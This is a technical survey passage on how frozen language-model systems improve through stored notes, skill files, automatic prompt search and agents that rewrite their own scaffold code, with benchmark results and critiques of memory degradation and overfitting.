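Linxi Zhao and colleagues went further in 2025 with what they call limited memory language models. They marked facts in the pretraining text, such as a person's date of birth, and replaced each one with a database query followed by its result. Training ignored errors in predicting the result, so the model was not pushed to memorize the date and learned to query the database instead. Changing the database entry then changes the model's answer, and the weights hold no old value that conflicts with the new one. This works only for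 facts that someone has marked and that fit into a database entry. Everything else the model learns from the text, including when to query the database, is still stored in the weights.

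## Notes a model writes from feedback

A frozen model can read a store that people wrote, such as Wikipedia articles or company regulations, and it can also write its own. In the usual loop, the system attempts a task, gets feedback, and has the model write a note about what to do differently. It saves the note, and when another task arrives, it puts a selection of the saved notes in the context. It occasionally revises or deletes old notes.

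Since the frozen model writes the notes itself, any new information in them has to come from the feedback or from what the system observed while it worked. Without feedback, the model can rely only on its own assessment of its work, and the note may be only a guess.

### From user corrections to playbooks

An early version of the loop stored users' corrections. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemPrompt, a system built around GPT-3, which often misinterpreted questions. For example, when a user wanted a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might answer "wood", which only sounds similar. MemPrompt had GPT-3 output its interpretation of the task along with its answer, so a user could reply that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning" without having to know the right answer. The system stored the question as a key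 and the correction as its value. For each new question, it looked for a stored question with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and, if it found one, added the correction to the prompt.

Across 300 questions on five kinds of word task, such as finding synonyms and writing definitions, GPT-3 understood the task 37% of the time alone and 98% of the time with MemPrompt, which adds a relevant past correction to the prompt. Filling the prompt with the most recent corrections instead gave 80% and cost about three times as much, so picking the relevant correction helped. It didn't help with unscrambling words, where the instructions are less ambiguous. On those tasks, MemPrompt scored 90%, the most recent corrections 91%, and GPT-3 alone 77%.

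These figures are close to a best case, because a program stood in for the user and gave the right correction, and the questions came from templates. They show a clear improvement on kinds of task that recur, since the questions used new words but the same five kinds of task. GPT-3 could already find synonyms, and the correction indicated which of its abilities to use.

In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model responds to a failed attempt by writing a few sentences about what went wrong. The system adds these notes to the context for another attempt at the same task. This is the easiest kind of repeated task, because even the input is the same. A note can help just by ruling out one wrong answer, so Reflexion's gains are weak evidence that such notes would help with new inputs. ExpeL, from the same year, drew rules from many tasks and kept a score for each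 rule.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which Qizheng Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, keeps its notes in a list called a playbook. The model attempts the task in one call, looks for lessons in the result in a second, and turns them into small additions to the list in a third. Each item has counters for how often it has helped and harmed. The model normally gets the whole playbook, which avoids a search that could miss the right item, but the list takes up more of the context as it grows.

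### Skill files written by people and by models

*Memento-Skills* stores larger units called skills. Each skill is a folder with a written description of a procedure, prompts, and sometimes scripts the system can run. A small trained model, the router, picks the skill for a new task. Similar wording is a poor guide to which skill will succeed, so the router was trained on invented requests to predict success. In the paper's comic dialogue, a customer asks about a refund and the system retrieves a case about password resets with a similarity of 0.91, which is high enough to pass MemPrompt's threshold.

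After each attempt, a judge compares the answer with the correct one and the system updates the skill's success rate. If the answer was wrong, the model writes a general tip, reads the record of the attempt and identifies the skill most responsible for the error. It then rewrites that skill, or creates a new one if the old skill has failed too often. The system then runs an automatic test and restores the earlier version if the new one fails.

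*Memento-Skills* reports that this revision raised scores by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Combined with the relative gains in the abstract, these figures imply that scores rose from about 52% to 66% on GAIA and from about 18% to 39% on the exam. Skills carried over to new questions best when the library covered the same subjects as the benchmark, as it did for the exam. A skill learned on one biology question can help with another, so this looks like improvement on recurring kinds of task. The improvement also depended on a judge that had the correct answers.

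The paper also cites a theorem that its method converges to the best retrieval policy, meaning the best way to choose among the skills in the library. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the library contains any good skills.

Many coding agents now use skill files, and people write most of the public ones. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents using no skill files, human-written files, and files the model had written for itself. The human-written files raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, and the self-written ones gave no benefit on average. But the model wrote its files before it attempted the task, so they contained only what it already knew. This makes the result a useful baseline for *Memento-Skills*, where the files also contain what the system learned from its failures.

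In *Agent Memory Patterns*, the software engineer Kellogg (2026) recommends that an agent finish a long investigation by recording what it found in a skill file, so that next time it only has to read the file. The agent is more likely to open a skill file at the right time than an ordinary file with the same text, because the skill's short description is always in the agent's instructions.

### Measuring the gain from experience

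A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system twice on the same series, once with its accumulated history and once starting afresh for each problem. (The benchmark is unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench, although it uses the same abbreviation.) The normalized gain is

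gain = (r_stateful − r_stateless) / (r_max − r_stateless)

where each r is an average reward and r_max is the highest possible. A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. This is the test of emptying M, expressed as a share of the possible improvement.

In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers the conventions should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

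The highest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no memory system at all, only the full history in its context. Five systems used GPT-5.4, which allows a comparison with the model held constant:

| System | What it carries forward | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | extracted facts, ten retrieved at each step | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Plain context | the full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
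| Codex | the history, shortened when it gets long | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | a playbook | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | notes the model updates at every turn | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did just as well at the same price. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad also did worse than plain context, scoring 18.2% against 25.4%. Each series had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything in context. A system that works for months will eventually have more history than fits in any context window.

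The benchmark mostly tests agents on tasks that recur, such as new questions about the same database. To see what carries over when conditions change, Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after each change from the gain on later ones. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on the first problem, so they benefited mainly from practice with the current version of the task. Even the best system improved very little in poker, adapting to a codebase, and studies of disease in different groups of people. In the disease studies, the agents seemed to follow misleading correlations, although experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern was learnable.

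### Anthropic's memory experiments

In November, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) described experiments with notes that its Claude models keep as files. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the company defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, anything learned within a single conversation, and the summaries that let a long conversation continue in a new context window. The most successful system in the Continual Learning Bench had no memory by this definition.

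The main difficulty is that the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear which notes will be useful later. Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", in which the model reviews the logs of past sessions while no user is waiting. It corrects notes, links them into a kind of wiki, and selects a few to load into the context at the start of every session. The selection has to stay small because too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following instructions.

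Anthropic tested which notes Claude models choose to keep while playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player collects eight badges on the way to the end. 杨 reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had one badge and 413 files, and was spending much of its effort searching the files. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game.

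The shorter notes may have helped, but the newer models are also much better at playing games, planning and reading the screen. Only runs of the same model with and without its files could separate these effects. Better evidence comes from one case in which the system clearly improved on a repeated task because a stored fact had changed. Claude had recorded the position of a building wrongly and kept falling into the same trap because it relied on that note. After comparing the note with the logs, it corrected the mistake and got through that part of the game.

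Anthropic also used the database questions from the Continual Learning Bench. According to 杨, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses it had never checked, while Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole loop, and its notes covered checked rules, earlier answers and known traps. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained considerably from their notes. Telling the model to record only its failures reduced the benefit.

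The gain from memory seems to grow as models improve, at least on this task, possibly because writing notes is a skill that depends on the weights. In the Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 gained more from its full history than from its own notes, so it was better at using experience than at summarising it. If note-writing does depend on the weights, training largely determines how much a frozen model can learn this way.

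The evidence for the wiki is weaker. On 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria with search plus a wiki and 53% with search alone, according to the Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough. Building and maintaining the wiki also takes extra computation.

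### Good notes that go unused

A correct note helps only if the model acts on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent ignored the correct, current value in 25 of the 55 difficult cases where retrieval had put it into the context. Better retrieval hardly changed this. Even agents with a clean transcript of everything ignored up to half of the facts when a task required several. A test that measures only whether a system can recall a fact will therefore overestimate how much the memory helps with actual work.

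*Decision Context* (2026) found that agents follow a note more consistently when it gives an instruction than when it describes an earlier correction. "Give prices in US dollars" should therefore work better than a record that a user once complained about a missing currency. The paper also points out that retrieval by similarity can miss a rule about currency, because the rule has nothing in common with most of the questions it applies to. Such rules have to be in the context all the time, or the system has to select them another way.

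Rules can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory, if they come up in cases they don't fit or override something the agent was already doing correctly. *Decision Context* recommends learning only from failures and corrections, and adding nothing when nothing needs to change. Anthropic, however, found that notes on failures alone were less useful, possibly because its agents were exploring unfamiliar surroundings, where a record of what worked is new information.

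### Guesses stored as facts

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers which found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it. One result is that systems store things nobody has told them. *StaleBench* (2026) gave a memory library 329 statements and afterwards found entries that matched none of them, such as "the user is likely interested in cycling". Searches missed the right fact in 14.7% of cases, partly because they returned the library's own comment on the fact instead.

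A guess saved in memory can do more damage than a guess in a single answer, because it reappears in later calls as if it were evidence, and the model cannot tell it from something a user said. Asawa and colleagues saw agents keep wrong early conclusions about the database even after feedback had shown their answers to be wrong.

The simplest protection against false notes is to record where each note came from. Anthropic's product page *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that links each memory to the agent and session that produced it, and lets developers undo changes. Developers can then trace a false note to its source, but somebody still has to notice that it is false.

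### Rules that have changed

Other notes are true when the system writes them and become false later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that learns which tool works for each type of task. The rules later reverse, and the tool that used to work fails. After the reversal, the agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with an append-only memory, which keeps every note active, compared with 31% with no memory.

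The paper gives a simple condition for this. Let ξ be the probability that an outdated note reaches the context, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξ · η > b

If an agent retrieves an outdated note in half of its tasks and follows it in 60% of those, the note causes errors in 30% of tasks. That outweighs a 20-point increase in the success rate from correct notes.

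TEPA gives each note a key, such as the type of task, and counts the results that support or contradict the note. When a note's estimated reliability drops too low, the system moves it to an archive that retrieval doesn't search. This raised the success rate after the reversal to 95%. A memory that replaced old notes with newer ones did no better than the append-only one, because it saved only successes and the agent rarely succeeded while it followed the old note.

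These runs used no language model. The agent was a deterministic program and the researchers supplied the keys, so the 21% and 31% illustrate the mechanism but aren't estimates of how often it affects real agents. In a further simulation, with users who change their preferences, TEPA's best version removed the harm but scored practically the same overall as no memory.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) found the same effect with real models. Its agents had to move through a grid with deadly squares, using notes about a layout that had since changed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4% when it relied on the notes. With no notes, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Removing the outdated entries before the model saw them raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points over the unfiltered notes, but the filter in that comparison had advance information about which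 entries were outdated.

Counters like those in ACE and ExpeL are slow to detect a change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that a note must lose all its accumulated credit before the system drops it. Suppose a note has 40 more successes than failures, and after a change it fails three times out of four. Its score then falls by an average of 0.5 per use, so it will last for about another 80 uses. If it fails only one time in four, because the change affected only some cases, its score keeps rising on average. The probability that the system never removes it is then at least 50% under ACE's rule and 89% under ExpeL's. Capping the credit would speed up detection, but the system would sometimes remove a good note after a run of bad luck.

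Overwriting an old value prevents it from conflicting with the new one but loses the history. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote its notes in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly. It is better to keep the old note and mark it as out of date, since a customer's previous address, for example, may matter for an old invoice.

The tense of a note can affect whether a model treats the fact as current. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) compared notes such as "is working on" and "works on" after the facts had become old. All three models tested rated facts in the first form 16 to 32 points less likely to still be true. If a memory system changes "she is staying in Lisbon" to "she stays in Lisbon" when it rewrites its notes, it removes a clue that the fact was temporary.

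### Notes worn away by rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that a model's notes can get worse as it updates them, even when all the experience behind them is correct and nothing in the world has changed. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update its notes after each. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles with these notes in its context. It still solved all of them when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once.

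The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the test used only puzzles the model had just solved, which guaranteed a perfect starting score. A second experiment, with ten complete runs on 33 puzzles, gives a better estimate. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, a loss of 20 points even though the notes were based on correct answers.

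The researchers also let four models manage their own notes, with full freedom to revise and delete them, and tested them on new puzzles of the same kinds:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, though Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above where it started. Each peak is the best of many noisy scores, so it exaggerates both the rise and the fall. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, gained the least, which qualifies Anthropic's finding. It already solved most of the puzzles, so its notes could add little.

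To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what the update step could do. With ordinary updates, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%. It scored 50.0% when it could add notes but not change old ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old notes while writing new ones. With the raw records of the solved puzzles and no notes, it scored 76.6%. The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging step, but these figures suggest that seeing the earlier notes does more harm. A mistaken lesson probably affects how the model interprets the next example, and so leads to more mistaken lessons. Deleting notes helped, as the model scored 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them.

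The model made errors in its notes by combining lessons from different kinds of puzzle or leaving out the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, for example, advice about moving an object interfered with tasks in which the object had to be cleaned first. When the model practised on one narrow family of puzzles, its score held up on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations, so the system had kept some answers without getting better at the recurring task.

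Raw records often did better than notes in other settings too. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with records of earlier attempts in its context and 79% with notes from ACE. But on a set of tasks involving everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE, four points more than with the best selection of raw records.

Anthropic's dreaming fits these results fairly well, because it uses the original logs as well as earlier notes. A system that keeps its logs can always rewrite its notes from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues concede that the system can't put all its logs in the context, since they grow without limit and don't directly show how one task resembles another. They recommend keeping the logs and summarising only occasionally, when the model has seen enough examples to tell which ones belong together.

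## Automatic search for better prompts and scaffold code

The systems in the previous section usually save a note before there is evidence that it helps. A developer can instead test first, by writing several versions of the system's instructions, scoring each one on examples with known answers, and keeping only the best. This process adjusts the text of the prompt, much as ordinary training adjusts the weights. The same approach works for the scaffold's code.

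### Optimizing a prompt by trial and error

The aim is to find the prompt π with the highest average score

J(π) = (1/n) Σ μ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the frozen model's answer to task xᵢ with the prompt π, and μ scores that answer between 0 and 1. The search has to try out whole prompts, and because finding the best one is NP-hard, as Yu and colleagues proved, it settles for a good one.

Automatic Prompt Engineer, a method from 2022, prompts a language model to write an instruction that would produce the answers in a few solved examples. It collects many such instructions, scores them on other examples and keeps the best. The compute it needs depends mainly on the number of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task with one candidate prompt.

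A score says how well a prompt did but gives no reason. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use the full record of each attempt as well. Their method, whose name stands for Genetic-Pareto, works as follows:

1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on every task in the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the system with it on a few feedback tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any messages from the scoring program, such as compiler errors.
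3. Give a language model the prompt, the records and the scores, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt. This is the reflection step, and the new prompt is a mutation of the old one.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then output the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

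In step 2, GEPA picks a prompt from the Pareto front, because always picking the one with the best average tends to get the search stuck on variations of one idea. A prompt is on the front if it has the best score on at least one selection task and no other prompt beats it on some tasks while matching it on the rest. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. C drops out because A solves both of its tasks and also task 3. B stays, despite its low average, because no other prompt solves task 4. GEPA then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each one leads. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 48.8 to 61.3, while always picking the prompt with the best average raised it to 54.9.

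The resulting prompts are much more detailed than the originals. For example, one system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the input and output fields. GEPA replaced that line with instructions to look for what the first search missed. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

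### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
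| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six, with a sixth of the rollouts on average. It used most of those rollouts to score candidates, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback tasks to find its best prompts.

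The comparison is convincing about learning from few rollouts, but less convincing about which method is better after longer training. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA also got more information from each rollout, because its reflecting model could read an explanation of the error, while GRPO learned from a single number. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes cases in which GEPA does worse than reinforcement learning, and suggests that a few large edits to a prompt explore fewer possibilities than many small changes to the weights.

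### Later tests and a simpler rival

How much GEPA helps depends on the task and on how well the model already does it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested it on two newer models that reason at length before answering. On 250 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had its largest win over GRPO, neither model improved, and for Qwen3.8-27B the search ended with the prompt it had started from. These models apparently already did what Qwen3 8B did only with the longer prompt.

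Part of the gain in mathematics also came from better answer formatting. DeepSeek mostly improved at finishing its answers in a form the scoring program could read, whereas Qwen solved more problems. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did, but found none better than the original in about 8,000 scored attempts.

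Reflection may also contribute less than GEPA's results suggest. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a simple search much like Automatic Prompt Engineer. With GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.1 over GEPA's six benchmarks, but the simple search used 55% fewer rollouts and cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench.

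The tie is less exact than it looks. The simple search did badly on HoVer at first, so Chen gave it about as many rollouts there as GEPA had. With the first HoVer result, its average would have been 59.6. Each figure also comes from a single run. Still, a method with no reflection achieved most of the improvement, so much of GEPA's gain probably comes from generating and testing many prompts.

### When a prompt fits only the scoring examples

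A prompt that wins such a search has usually been lucky as well as good. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of the luck. If a search scores k prompts on the same n examples and none of them is really better than the original, the best will still appear better by about

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new score and the old one. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine prompts on 100 examples and σ was 0.181, so luck alone could produce a gain of 3.8 points. The observed gain was 1.3 points. In mathematics, the formula gives 3.4 points and the observed gain was 6.0.

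Testing on held-out examples, which played no part in the search, shows which gains are real. On these examples, the HotpotQA prompt scored 0.8 points below the original, and the mathematics prompt kept 4.4 points of its gain. A related method, SkillOpt, edits a file of written advice and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a set of selection examples. With Qwen, it accepted one edit that raised the HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the selection examples but lowered it by 3.2 points on the held-out ones.

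Chen found an even larger gap on IFBench, where the best prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on the selection examples and 51.5% on the test. The search seems to have scored about 20 prompts on 30 examples. By the formula, luck would then explain at most about 22 points of the gap, so the selection examples must also have been easier than the test. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search raised the selection score but lowered the test score. Long prompts should make the problem worse, since Yu and colleagues' guarantee requires more examples as the prompt gets longer. GEPA's prompts for GPT-4.1-mini were three to six times as long as those from the simple search.

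### Agents that rewrite their own code

A prompt can tell a model to edit a file carefully, but the search has to change the scaffold's code to give the model a better editing tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent changes its own scaffold code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming tasks.

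The search starts from one simple agent with a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Progress levelled off early when a fixed agent made all the changes. Without the archive, a single bad change limited all later versions.

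Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The original agent could only handle whole files, but the best one could view selected lines and replace a piece of text. It also made several attempts at each problem and picked the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain was specific to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks that guided the search, so they are probably too high as well.

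The rules for picking parents and keeping the archive were fixed. Later systems vary this part of the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

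Other 2026 systems leave the rewriting to a separate agent. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Code a folder with the code, scores and complete records of every scaffold tried so far, and has it write a better one. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. Access to the complete records greatly improved results on a text classification task, where the median scaffold scored 50.0 when the agent could read them, 34.9 when it had summaries instead and 34.6 when it had only code and scores.

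On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% with the best scaffold Meta-Harness started from, which was built by hand. Meta-Harness raised the score to 76.4%, a gain of one or two tasks, but its search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. *Evo-Harness* (2026) reports a larger gain with the same model, from 62.9% to 73.0%, but its final score is still below the 74.7% that Meta-Harness started from. A large gain can simply mean that the search began with a poor scaffold.

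### Carrying a scaffold over to other tasks and models

Results on a benchmark that the search never used are better evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from the search on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Its best agent from the search on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. *DarwinX* (2026) applied a scaffold from Terminal-Bench 2.1 unchanged to SWE-bench Verified and raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.8% to 84.2%. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based its search on 300 recorded attempts at tasks from outside the test benchmarks, comparing successes with failures on the same task. The resulting scaffold scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above the strongest baseline, GPT-6 Astra.

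All of these tests involve programming or command-line work, so they show improvement on related kinds of task. *Raven* (2026) covers a wider range, including mathematics and professional work. It reports gains on held-out tasks from all seven of its benchmarks, but the search used other tasks from those same benchmarks.

Meta-Harness's text classification scaffold reads labelled examples and selects what to store and what to show the model. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE's playbook and 67.0% for the model without examples. In the notation of the first section, the search had improved the functions g and u. The better way of using examples carried over to the new datasets, though each one still had to supply its own labelled examples.

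Whether a scaffold also works with another model depends on what the search fixed. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts made for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But in *VERSE* (2026), ten scaffolds developed with one model gave almost no benefit on average with another. Fixes for common problems, such as quotation marks that break a shell command, carried over, but corrections for one model's habits did not. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent probably worked with other models because almost any model works better with a tool that can edit part of a file.

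### Losing abilities when the scaffold grows

A system can still lose abilities when its model's weights are frozen. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a developer only adds to the scaffold. The agents start with the most widely needed tools and get more rarely needed ones in later stages. Earlier tasks come back unchanged, and the tools they require are still available. Other versions of the test add skill files, or specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work. In the basic setting, the system carries no notes from one stage to the next, so any consistent loss on earlier tasks comes from having more options to choose from.

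Backward transfer is the relative change in performance on earlier tasks. By this measure, the worst losses were 5.3% with added tools, 4.0% with added skills and 34.7% with added agents. All three count as forgetting in a practical sense, because the system now fails at things it could do before, even though its weights are unchanged.

The 34.7% needs some caution because it comes from the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where Codex passed only about 4% of 63 tasks. If the figure refers to tasks passed, it could amount to a single task. The small loss with skills may also be misleading, because GPT-5 used almost none of the available skills, so a longer list could hardly distract it.

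The benchmark's other half, which simulates office systems, gives clearer evidence of how the failures arise. On tasks that Codex had solved and later failed, the lead agent had changed its choice of specialists about twice as much as on tasks Codex still solved. The lead agent more often stopped calling specialists that it had used successfully before than called irrelevant new ones, which it rarely did. Extra tools could also help. GPT-5 passed 30.2% of these tasks with every tool available, compared with 26.0% with only the required tools, although it used almost three times as many tokens.

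### Losing abilities when the tasks change

The search itself can also cause forgetting, by overwriting an old rule with a new one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave a frozen Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 training tasks, each block of a different kind, without announcing the changes. They measured the gain on each kind of task right after its own block (plasticity) and the losses caused by the other blocks (stability). These are the averages over four sequences, in percentage points:

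| Method | What it changes | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | notes, one retrieved per task | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | one section of the prompt | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | prompt, notes, skills and code | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

GEPA learned the most and finished ahead, even though it also lost the most. The stability score counts losses but not gains, so random variation alone would make it negative, and scores only slightly below zero may mean little. Meta-Harness looked stable in two of the sequences mainly because it rejected at least half of its proposed changes.

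Individual cases show the overwriting more clearly. In one sequence, the agent first practised on incomplete requests, where it should ask the user for the missing information, and then on complete requests, where asking lowers the score. GEPA's prompt raised the score on incomplete requests by 15.5 points. After the practice on complete requests, only 2.5 points of that gain remained, and the agent asked for missing information in 11% of cases instead of 30%. In another sequence, GEPA condensed 3,386 characters of advice about databases into 1,034 when a new kind of task arrived, and the gain on one of the databases disappeared. When the tasks had nothing in common, GEPA sometimes added a new section and left the old ones unchanged, and in those cases the earlier gains remained.

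Separate notes avoid overwriting, but retrieval can still pick the wrong one. Complete and incomplete requests use nearly the same words, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. ReasoningBank retrieved a note from the wrong kind of request for 52% of the incomplete requests, and its gain on them fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points.

The rule "ask if something is missing, and otherwise go ahead" would have covered both kinds of request, but GEPA received feedback on only one half of it at a time. Mixing old and new tasks, as in replay, didn't help here. With all four kinds of task from the longest sequence shuffled together, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as rules for different tasks competed for space in the same prompt.

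## Stored programs and repeated passes through the model

A language model sends every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Running the frozen model again on its own output adds computation. The scaffold can also put several candidate answers in the context of the second pass, so that the model can compare them.

### A second pass over the same question

Levine and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions without any retrieved passages, where J1-Large scored 21.6% with one pass and a trained soft prompt.

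In the first version of the experiment, the system sampled 16 answers from this model and added them to the question. It then ran the same frozen model again, with a second soft prompt trained to produce the final answer. This raised the score to 23.4%. Shorter training runs on the development set show how the number of candidates mattered:

| Candidates | Right answer among them (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
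|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 27 | 20.4 |
| 16 | 33 | 20.5 |
| 64 | 44 | 20.2 |

A perfect judge would have scored 44% with 64 candidates. The model scored far lower, because each new sample usually added another wrong answer. The judge also had the same weights as the model that produced the candidates. If those weights made a wrong answer more probable than the right one in the first pass, the judge was likely to choose it in the second.

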